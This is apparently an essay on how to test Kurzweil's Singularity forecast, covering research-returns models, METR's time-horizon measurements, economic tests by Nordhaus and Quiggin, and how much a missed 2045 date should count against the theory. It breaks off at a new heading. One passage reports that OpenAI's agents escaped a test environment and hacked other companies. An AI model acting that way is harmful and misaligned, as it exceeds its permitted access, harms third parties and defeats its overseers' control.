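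Kurzweil doesn't believe in the infinity. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and he thinks the data fit the double exponential of his price formula, which stays finite at every date. To explain that shape he uses a network effect. If each user of a network with *n* users gets a benefit proportional to log *n*, the whole network is worth *n* log *n*. Applied to knowledge, this gives

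d*W*/d*t* = *W* + *W* ln *W*

Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, proposed that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users (*n*²), but Kurzweil considers this an overstatement. The difference matters because a *W*² term in the growth law would again make *W* infinite in a finite time. The table shows how long successive doublings take under four growth laws, all starting from *W* = 1.

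| Doubling | d*W*/d*t* = √*W* | d*W*/d*t* = *W* | d*W*/d*t* = *W* + *W* ln *W* | d*W*/d*t* = *W*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Second | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Third | 1.66 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.125 |
| Fourth | 2.34 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.063 |

The doubling time shrinks in both right-hand columns, so a shrinking doubling time is a sign of self-acceleration but doesn't prove that the curve is heading for infinity. No physical quantity can become infinite, so something has to slow the growth first, as happened with the population growth described by Heinz von Foerster's 1960 equation. The equation predicted a crisis on 13 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*.

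Computing power per dollar has already failed the test for self-accelerating growth, because its doubling time has not kept shrinking as Kurzweil expected. AI research is a more promising place to look for such growth, now that AI does part of the research.

### When AI does the research

Suppose AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research on AI software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next improvement may be harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research effort, usually written *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

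Each new doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, and twice the workforce does it. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

If *r* is 2, the factor is 0.71, so the doublings come faster and faster. If *r* is 0.5, the factor is 2, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the growth rate falls but never reaches zero. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. In Kurzweil's notation *a* = 2 − 1/*r*, so *r* is above 1 exactly when *a* is. The calculation assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much work. If they get in each other's way, the factor moves closer to 1 but stays on the same side of it.

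Existing estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), of Epoch AI, examined several kinds of software. They estimated *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, though the second figure is much less certain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) settled on a central value of 1.2 for AI software and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. At the ends of the range, each doubling takes either almost three times as long as the last or 39% less time, so the past data don't show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

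The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that they found that AI progress is accelerating but that each unit of progress takes more and more research spending. They conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out, because any finite *r* already allows for ideas getting harder to find. An explosion would require AI to get better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find.

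The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It tracked an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

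Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them up to twelve times as productive, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence.

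Even if the figure is exactly right, we can't tell from a doubled pace whether *r* is above 1. If AI suddenly contributed as much research as the whole human staff, research effort would double and progress would speed up at once, whatever the value of *r*. After AI has taken over the work, the pace keeps rising if *r* is above 1 and drops again if it is below 1. Anthropic hasn't reached that stage, since METR heard that AI mostly assists human researchers there. METR saw no serious bottleneck for the next twelve months, which is mildly encouraging for those who expect an explosion, but it changed its mind about this several times during the investigation.

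OpenAI's figures show less acceleration. On its own version of the index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's public index shows a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, although the two figures cover different models and periods. OpenAI's research also still depends on people. *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents finished 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. As long as people have to do the remaining tasks, those tasks limit the overall speed of research, and the simple formula for *r* does not yet apply.

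### How long a task AI can finish

METR also produces the best-known curve of AI progress. It gives models tasks that skilled people have done and records how long the people took. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. In March 2025, METR first estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models now have a horizon of 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025.

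A fall in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is what self-accelerating growth should produce, but its timing fits less well. METR (2026) had already calculated a doubling time of 109 days, also 3.6 months, for the period since 2024. The figure dropped to 89 days when METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026. So the curve seems to have become steeper once, around 2024, and to have kept about the same slope since, whereas under self-acceleration it should have become steeper again.

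A single change of slope has an ordinary explanation. Around that time developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. *METR Time Horizons* argues that this will speed up progress only until such training accounts for a sizeable share of all computing spending, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November figure does not yet show a slowdown.

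These comparisons depend on the doubling time, which holds up fairly well when METR's method is varied. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it to allow for failed human attempts and other uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and it never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

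Measuring the newest models is also getting harder. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, it estimated a horizon of twelve hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test, few of which were very long. In January she had predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low. METR has since measured a horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks, which is close to her January prediction.

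METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of these tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so this weakness could hold back the feedback that an intelligence explosion needs.

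Company data point to a similar gap. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, which implies a horizon of a few hours at most, perhaps a tenth of METR's figure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening, because the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's chart suggests. He measures the horizon at 80% success, a stricter standard. But OpenAI warns that staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

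OpenAI has proposed another measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before any further training. In its data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being nearly three years apart, while GPT-6.2 scored far better. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that during the flat period, later stages of training produced large gains that perplexity leaves out. Anyone who relied on perplexity alone could therefore report stagnation until 2025 and an explosion afterwards.

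### Nordhaus's economic tests

If AI is about to transform human life, the economy should show signs of it. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) looks for those signs. In Nordhaus's version of the thesis, growth can explode even if invention itself never speeds up. Whether it does depends on how easily information can replace labour, energy and materials. Information cannot replace food, for example. If it is a poor substitute for such things, the economy soon has all the computing it can use, and further improvement hardly matters.

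Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily buyers replace one input with another. When an input gets cheaper, its share of total spending rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes Nordhaus's example, in which the elasticity between labour and information capital is 1.25 and capital gets 10% more effective every year. Capital then takes a growing share of income, and economic growth keeps accelerating even though the rate of innovation stays the same. Starting from a third of all income, capital's share would pass 42% within twenty years, so an explosion of this kind would give decades of warning.

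Nordhaus first tested the demand side. He took 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012 and checked whether people spent a larger share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest. They generally spent a smaller share, so the elasticity was below 1. He then derived six predictions for the supply side:

| As a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found in the United States |
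|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up. | It had slowed down. |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100%. | It was rising, but slowly. |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate. | Outside computing they were getting cheaper only slowly, with no acceleration. |
| The stock of capital grows relative to output. | It was shrinking slightly relative to output. |
| Information makes up more and more of the capital stock. | Its share was rising, but slowly. |
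| Wage growth speeds up. | It had slowed down. |

Four of the six predictions failed, and only the two on capital's share and information capital had the right sign. The journal version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), kept the conclusion that a singularity is not near. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, interprets "not near" as not before 2100.

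The tests are well designed, since they could have come out the other way and anyone can repeat them with new figures. But Nordhaus's data predate the spread of language models, and his extrapolation assumes the elasticity stays constant. Whatever the figures since 1929 show, the elasticity would rise if a system arrived that could do an office worker's whole job, because it would be a much closer substitute for the worker than a computer that only calculates. Noahpinion similarly points out that electric motors and computer-controlled machines did little for productivity until they were worth adopting, then raised it quickly in the places that adopted them. If AI follows the same pattern, growth may accelerate with less warning than Nordhaus's smooth model implies.

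The clearest change since Nordhaus wrote is the boom in spending on AI chips and data centres, which should raise the share of information capital. That share was one of the two tests whose results already fit the Singularity thesis, so a further rise would be weaker evidence than a change in productivity or wages.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

The economist John Quiggin reached a similar condition with a shorter argument. In October 2026, he republished his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) because he thought it already contained the analysis that the current debate needs. The original, *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), accepts that computing will keep getting cheaper and asks what people will do with it. They might mostly do the same things as before, but very fast. Computing would then become nearly free, like air, and add nothing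 further to economic growth. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, as they had with photography and music, and each industry would then improve as fast as computers do. Quiggin estimates that when communications went digital around 1990, their rate of technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70%.

The elasticity of demand for computing determines which of these futures occurs. If the price of computing halves, its share of the economy grows if people buy more than twice as much and shrinks if they buy less than that. Only an elasticity very close to 1 allows the familiar growth of around 3% a year to continue, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above 1. He suggested it might stay near there because, in problems such as weather forecasting, each equal step of improvement takes many times more computing than the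 last, so even an exponential fall in price produces only steady progress.

In Nordhaus's analysis, high elasticity of demand can raise the economy's growth rate only to that of its fastest-growing sector. A growth rate that rises without limit requires substitution in production. Quiggin doesn't claim that growth would exceed the fastest sector's rate, but observes that a few years of growth at 70% would make most current economic calculations irrelevant.

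Epoch AI's sales figures for 2023 to 2025 are little evidence of how buyers respond to price, so they don't strongly support the explosive case. Spending on AI chips rose about sixteenfold while computing per dollar rose only 2.5-fold, which would imply an elasticity of about 4 if the lower price had caused all of the extra purchases. But AI models also became far more useful in those years, and companies bought chips for customers they hoped to have later.

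In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a second repost at the end of November, Quiggin (2026) asks whether demand will grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. He now finds it a bit more plausible that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone. He links to a chart that shows spending on AI levelling off, but adds that no one can tell for sure. A few flat months are weak evidence because earlier growth was so uneven.

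### Modis's S-shaped curve

The forecaster Theodore Modis accepts that change has accelerated for most of history but thinks the acceleration is ending. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he collected thirteen lists of the most important turning points since the big bang and measured the gaps between them. Shorter gaps mean faster change. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic, or S-shaped, curve and preferred the logistic one, on which growth was already at its maximum.

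In logistic growth the rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling is used up, so at a tenth of the ceiling it is only 10% lower than at the start. At half the ceiling it has fallen by half, and the difference from an exponential is obvious. Modis's two curves have now reached the stage where their predictions differ:

- The exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. Modis's later update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reports that none of them appeared.
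- By Modis (2012), the exponential curve required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century.
- The logistic curve in the update put the next milestone around 2033, and Modis suggested that it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

The exponential curve has clearly failed on Modis's count, but his own curve has not done well either. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he already counts AI as a milestone, about as important as the Internet, years before the date his curve predicted. He now expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he still holds that novelty may soon begin to slow.

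The weak point of these tests is the list of milestones, which depends on judgments such as counting AI as one event rather than five and treating it as equal in importance to the Internet. Someone who believes growth is exponential could count language models, automated mathematics and AI research agents separately and find three milestones within a few years. Modis's forecasts would be a much better test if independent historians chose the milestones without knowing which curve their choices favoured.

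### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumption

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rests the argument for an intelligence explosion on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If machines 10% more intelligent than people can build successors 10% more intelligent than themselves, and so on, intelligence grows without limit. If the gains shrink to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, it levels off about 21% above the human level. Chalmers thinks shrinking gains are unlikely. He points out that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to an enormous difference in what they designed.

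David Thorstad (2024), also a philosopher, replies in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that such growth assumptions lack support. An explosion needs growth to keep accelerating until machines far surpass people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that requires strong evidence. Ideas usually get harder to find. A process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part, so one bottleneck is enough to stop the acceleration. Hardware faces physical limits, and in fields such as chess, exponentially more computing has produced only linear gains in performance. A single jump in what somebody designs, such as Turing's success, is no evidence that the next jump will be as large.

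Thorstad is right that Chalmers's example is thin, but his own evidence is less damaging than it seems. The standard case of ideas getting harder to find is the computer chip. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over the four decades they studied, research effort therefore doubled a little more than four times, while density doubled about twenty times. This gives an *r* of about 5, far above the threshold for an explosion. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find while returns stay high enough for acceleration. This does not mean that chip design would explode if AI took it over, because chips also need factories that take years to build.

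The point about linear gains depends on the scale. On the Elo scale of chess strength, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in odds. Without an agreed unit of intelligence, neither side can say in general whether the gains are shrinking.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is the part of his case that has held up best. OpenAI's uneven success rates and the useless tests that models designed for METR are bottlenecks of the kind he describes. Some people expect them to disappear soon. Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics because researchers can check the answers in both, and that models went from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous mathematics problems in about three years. The comparison seems plausible for making a training run more efficient, but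 less so for deciding which research direction will prove useful in two years.

The evidence from 2026 changes the burden of proof. When Thorstad wrote, no company had measured AI speeding up its own development, but METR has since found a doubling at one of them. The growth assumption now has some empirical support, though still none for its demanding part, that the acceleration continues over many doublings. Chalmers's defenders can reply that it needn't continue for long. At a few months per doubling, five or six doublings of efficiency on the same chips would be a dramatic change, although it would fall well short of machines as far above people as the Singularity thesis requires.

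### Readings that would count for and against

Suppose that AI did all AI research from now on, and that METR's time horizon grew in step with software quality. At Forethought's central value for *r* of 1.2, the horizon's doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to 1.8 by about April 2028, after six more doublings. At the value for Stockfish, 0.8, it would rise to about seven months, METR's original estimate, by the summer of 2028. Neither assumption is true yet, and more chips would speed up both paths, but the paths differ enough that a few years of records could distinguish them. The thresholds below follow from this difference, and the others are matters of judgement.

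| What to measure | Reading for self-acceleration | Reading against it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of METR's time horizon | Below two months by mid-2028 | Above five months by mid-2028 |
| Pace of model improvement at a company where AI does nearly all the research | It keeps rising without faster growth in computing. | It jumps once and then falls back. |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Agents also master the kinds of task at which they now fail, and much longer ones. | Agents finish the easy kinds, and people still do the rest. |
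| US productivity and wages | The growth of both speeds up for five years or more. | Both grow at their old rates ten years after AI can do most office work. |
| Computing's share of all spending | It rises as computing gets cheaper. | It falls as computing gets cheaper. |
| Milestones as important as the Internet, chosen by independent historians | Several more before 2033 | None before about 2050 |

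A deliberate slowdown would spoil most of these tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked all leading AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have supported the call. If they do and the doubling time rises to six months, the rise will be very weak evidence about *r*. Chalmers allowed for such cases by making his forecast conditional on the absence of "defeaters", which include a decision not to continue. To keep the tests useful during a slowdown, the companies would have to publish how much computing and research effort they held back.

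## How strongly a missed date counts against a theory

If 2045 ends without a Singularity, Kurzweil's dated prediction will be false, but we still won't know how much of his theory was wrong. That depends on the other assumptions behind the date and on how likely the theory made the event by then. A theory loses almost all its credibility if it implied the event was nearly certain by that date, but rather little if it implied less than even odds.

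### What else the date depends on

In 1850 the French physicist Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied the opposite. Half a century later, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that the experiment alone did not disprove that light consists of particles. The prediction also depended on Newton's assumptions about how water attracts the particles, so a physicist could change those assumptions instead.

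Duhem's point applies to every theory. As the philosopher Kyle Stanford explains in *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, a hypothesis has observable consequences only when combined with other beliefs, including beliefs about how the measuring instruments work. If the prediction fails, we can logically conclude only that the hypothesis or at least one of those beliefs is false.

The philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the idea to all knowledge, including logic and mathematics, and many writers now speak of the Duhem–Quine thesis. Gillies, in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, calls that name something of a misnomer because the two men's views differ in important ways. Duhem's narrower view is enough here, since a missed Singularity date is unlikely to lead anyone to revise logic or mathematics.

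Kurzweil's date of 2045 needs at least six assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail | What the failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| A brain performs about 10¹⁶ cps. | Programs as capable as a person need far more computing. | The date was too early, but the rest of the theory could stand. |
| Computing gets cheaper at an increasing rate. | Prices fall steadily or level off. | The trend claim is false, at least in its accelerating form. |
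| The world spends about $1 trillion a year on computing. | Investors lose interest. | Little about what the technology could have done |
| The software is ready in time. | Machines have the computing power but not the ability. | The intelligence claim is false or needs more time. |
| No catastrophe intervenes. | A war destroys the chip factories. | Almost nothing about the theory |
| Nobody slows AI down on purpose. | Governments or companies hold it back. | It depends on whether the theory allowed for this. |

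People can check most of the assumptions behind the predicted date separately, so a defender in 2046 cannot simply blame whichever one is most convenient. Low spending will be a poor excuse unless the current investment boom collapses. Price records already contradict the assumption that computing gets cheaper at an increasing rate, so anyone who accepts those records has a reason to doubt the date now, nineteen years before the deadline.

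The list also limits how confident a forecaster can be. Suppose somebody believes the general theory completely and gives each of the six assumptions a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or 53%. To reach 95%, they would need more than 99% confidence in each assumption. The assumptions are not independent, since a war would disrupt both spending and chip prices, and this makes it somewhat more likely that all six hold. A Singularity might also arrive by another route if one of them failed. Even so, 95% confidence in a date that depends on this many assumptions is hard to justify.

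### Exceptions for disasters and decisions

Some forecasters say in advance that certain failures won't count against their theory. Kurzweil makes an informal allowance for disasters. Scott Aaronson writes in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil acknowledges occasional snags in his exponential curves, such as the Great Depression and the Second World War. These examples limit what a disaster can excuse, because Kurzweil's price charts still show a long, fairly regular climb through both events. If a world war disrupted the curve so little, a recession in the 2030s could not explain a delay of several decades.

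Chalmers qualifies each premise of his argument for superintelligence more explicitly, with the phrase "absent defeaters". He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and gives disasters, disinclination and active prevention as examples. He points out that if the word covered anything that would prevent a singularity, his conclusion would be the almost trivial claim that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it.

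Chalmers's definition of a defeater still leaves a grey area. If people lack the resources to build such a machine, one can say that circumstances kept them from using their capacity, or that they never had the capacity. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry and thinks it matters little for his purposes. But it would matter in 2046 if no Singularity had occurred and the money for data centres had run out in the 2030s. A defender could call the lack of money a defeater, and a critic could answer that a Singularity too expensive to build was never going to happen.

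If the Singularity has not happened by 2045, that would not contradict Chalmers. He expects human-level AI "within centuries", with each further step taking decades at most. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

An exception can excuse a theory from a missed date, but it should also lower the probability given to the forecast beforehand. Prinz (2013), replying to Chalmers, observes that the likelihood of superintelligence depends on the likelihood of defeaters, meaning things that would prevent it. Suppose a forecaster gives a Singularity by 2045 a 95% chance if nobody interferes, and sees one chance in three of a slowdown that would rule it out. The forecast they announce should be about 63%. If they announce 95% and mention the exception only after a miss, they have claimed more confidence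 than they had.

### The calls to slow AI down in 2026

The last assumption in the table became a practical concern this year. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for one now, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

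Dario Amodei has called for a slowdown in AI development, though he rejects a full pause. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, date a new phase of the debate from his essay of 12 September. He followed it on 30 November with an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his proposals, which include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

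These measures would account for very different delays. Six weeks is negligible over nineteen years. To estimate the effect of the waiting period, suppose that a new generation of models appears every year, that each one triggers a 90-day wait, and that all progress stops during the wait. Each year of progress then takes 455 days, so the nineteen years to the end of 2045 become almost 24, and the date moves to 2050. With a new generation every six months, it would move to 2055. Both dates are upper limits, because other research could continue during the wait. A defender of the thesis could therefore blame the waiting period for a delay of some years, but not for a Singularity that had still not come in 2080. An effective worldwide ban would account for any delay for as long as it lasted.

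A slowdown need not make the whole thesis untestable. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues that chip makers and data centres should carry on as before, and that companies should slow only the release of new models. If they did, the trend and crossing claims could be tested as planned, and outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could test the intelligence claim. Only the rupture claim, which concerns life outside the laboratory, would have to be tested later.

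A delay caused by policy may refute a prediction or leave it untested, depending on how the forecaster worded it. "There will be a Singularity by 2045" is false if none occurs by then, whatever the reason. If the forecaster adds "unless governments prevent it", a ban leaves the prediction untested. But some versions of the thesis rule out successful prevention. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that Kurzweil takes his law of accelerating returns to prove that the Singularity is inevitable. Vinge argued in 1993 that even governments in deadly fear of the Singularity could not stop progress towards it, because the advantage of having the technology first is too great. A ban that held for decades would count heavily against both claims.

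Amodei shares part of Vinge's reasoning. He calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. Observer reports that China suspects American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it from catching up. If a slowdown in the United States only let Chinese companies take the lead, that would support Vinge's view of competition. It would hardly excuse a missed date, because the work would have continued elsewhere.

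A prediction with an exception is still testable if the forecaster says in advance what triggers the exception and how far it extends the deadline. For example, a forecaster could write today that the deadline moves one year later for every year in which a binding law stops the training of more capable models in all countries with leading AI companies, and that a fall in investment does not count. An outsider in 2046 could then decide from public records whether the exception applied. Without such terms, a company whose models had stopped improving could say it had chosen to hold back, and forecasters would have an incentive to agree.

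By that standard, nothing that has happened so far changes the deadline. A binding American law doesn't look close either. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to avoid a filibuster. But overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which Wiblin considers pretty hard at today's level of concern. That judgement covers the next two years, and the politics of the 2030s could be quite different.

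### Belief after a miss and after a hit

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, turns the question of how much a miss should count into arithmetic. It needs a starting belief in the theory, the chance of the event by the date if the theory is true, and the chance if the theory is false. For a miss,

belief afterwards = *p* × (1 − *t*) / [*p* × (1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)]

where *p* is the starting belief, *t* the chance of the event if the theory is true and *f* the chance if it is false. Take even odds to start with, so that *p* is 50%, and let *f* be 10%. If the theory made the event 95% likely, a miss leaves a belief of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or about 5%. If it made the event only 40% likely, the result is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.90), which is 40%.

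| Chance of the event by the date, if the theory is true | Belief in the theory after a miss | Belief after a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 80% |
| 60% | 31% | 86% |
| 95% | 5% | 90% |
| 99% | 1% | 91% |

A hit raises belief in the cautious theory almost as much as in the bold one, and a miss lowers it far less. If a theory gives its prediction a 99% chance instead of 95%, belief in the theory ends up less than one percentage point higher after a hit, but only about a fifth as high after a miss. However, people planning for 2045 learn less from a theory that gives a 40% chance of a Singularity by then than from a bolder one.

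The starting belief also matters. Someone who began 90% sure of the bold theory would still give it 33% after a miss, while someone who began at 10% would drop to about 0.6%. Both should divide their odds on the theory by 18, but an enthusiast and a sceptic can remain far apart afterwards without either reasoning badly.

The 10% chance of a Singularity if the theory is false was more plausible in 2005 than it is now, because AI has since advanced by a route that Kurzweil's theory did not predict and that could also lead to radical change by 2045. If the chance under rival theories is instead 50%, a Singularity by 2045 would raise belief in the bold theory only from 50% to about 66%, but a miss would still cut it to 9%.

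The same arithmetic shows how a slowdown can leave a prediction untested. Under a strict worldwide ban, a Singularity by 2045 would be very unlikely whether or not Kurzweil is right about technology. If the chance is 2% either way, a miss leaves a 50% belief in his theory unchanged. A milder slowdown might reduce the chance from 95% to 60% if the theory is true and from 10% to 5% if it is false, and a miss would then lower belief from 50% to 30%. Critics and defenders can therefore argue about how much a policy weakened the test.

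### Why "later, but soon" can be rational

A forecaster who misses a date can be right to say that the event is still close, though saying so invites ridicule. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, analysed a problem that shows why. Someone is looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. If it is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any of the drawers. The person opens them one at a time.

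| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

The reason is easier to see if the desk has ten drawers, two of them locked, and the letter is certainly in one of the ten. Each drawer starts with a 10% chance of holding the letter, so the chance of finding it in one of the eight unlocked drawers is 80%. After four of these turn out to be empty, six drawers remain, all equally likely, and four of them are unlocked. The chance of finding the letter has fallen to 4/6, or about 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen to 1/6, or about 17%. Each empty drawer makes it more likely that the letter is in a locked one, but it also raises the chance for the next drawer because fewer places remain.

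Few people see both effects unaided. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students versions of this problem and of an equivalent one about waiting for a bus late at night. Only twelve saw that the overall chance falls while the chance for the next step rises. Many held one of the two figures fixed, including a student who insisted that the probability of the letter being in the desk was 80%, "and that's it!" The researchers gave 54 other students the desk with the locked drawers. A third answered correctly, but none of them went on to solve the bus problem.

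Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gave the Singularity an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2065, spread evenly over eight five-year periods. If it has not arrived by the end of 2045, the forecaster should lower the chance of its arriving by the end of 2065 from 80% to 67%, and raise the chance of its arriving in 2046–2050 from 10% to 17%. Assuming it does arrive within the forty years, the average expected date has moved from the beginning of 2046 to the beginning of 2056, but the expected wait has shrunk from twenty years to ten.

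Kurzweil could use this defence only in part, because he did not spread his forecast evenly. Suppose someone gives a 75% chance that the Singularity happens in 2041–2045, a 5% chance that it happens later, and a 20% chance that it never happens. Because most of the probability is on those five years, a miss cuts the chance that it will ever happen from 80% to 20% (5 out of the remaining 25).

The argument also requires each failure to rule out a possibility. Falk and colleagues consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has searched and may open the same one again. If the letter is in the desk, every attempt has the same chance of finding it. After four failures, the chance that it is there is 70%, and the chance that the next attempt will succeed has fallen from 10% to 9%. In this kind of search, "later, but soon" is a mistake, because each failure makes success on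 the next attempt less likely.

Waiting for the Singularity resembles an orderly search if the obstacle is a known amount of computing. Every year of growth then brings the threshold closer, and an uneventful year rules out one more place where it might have been. If the Singularity depends instead on an idea that somebody might have in any year, an uneventful year doesn't make it more likely to arrive the next year. Kurzweil's theory is of the first type, so a defender can fairly claim rising odds for the next few years, as long as computing has kept growing.

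In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a calculation of the second type, quoted in a note to the online copy of the chapter by Falk and colleagues. They treated each year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded AI as a field, as a separate trial with the same chance of producing human-level AI. The probability of 56 years without success would be only 0.3% if the yearly chance were 10%, but 57% if it were 1%. The years without success are therefore strong evidence against a high yearly chance, but they hardly help to decide whether human-level AI was a century or a million years away.

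### The Parkfield earthquake

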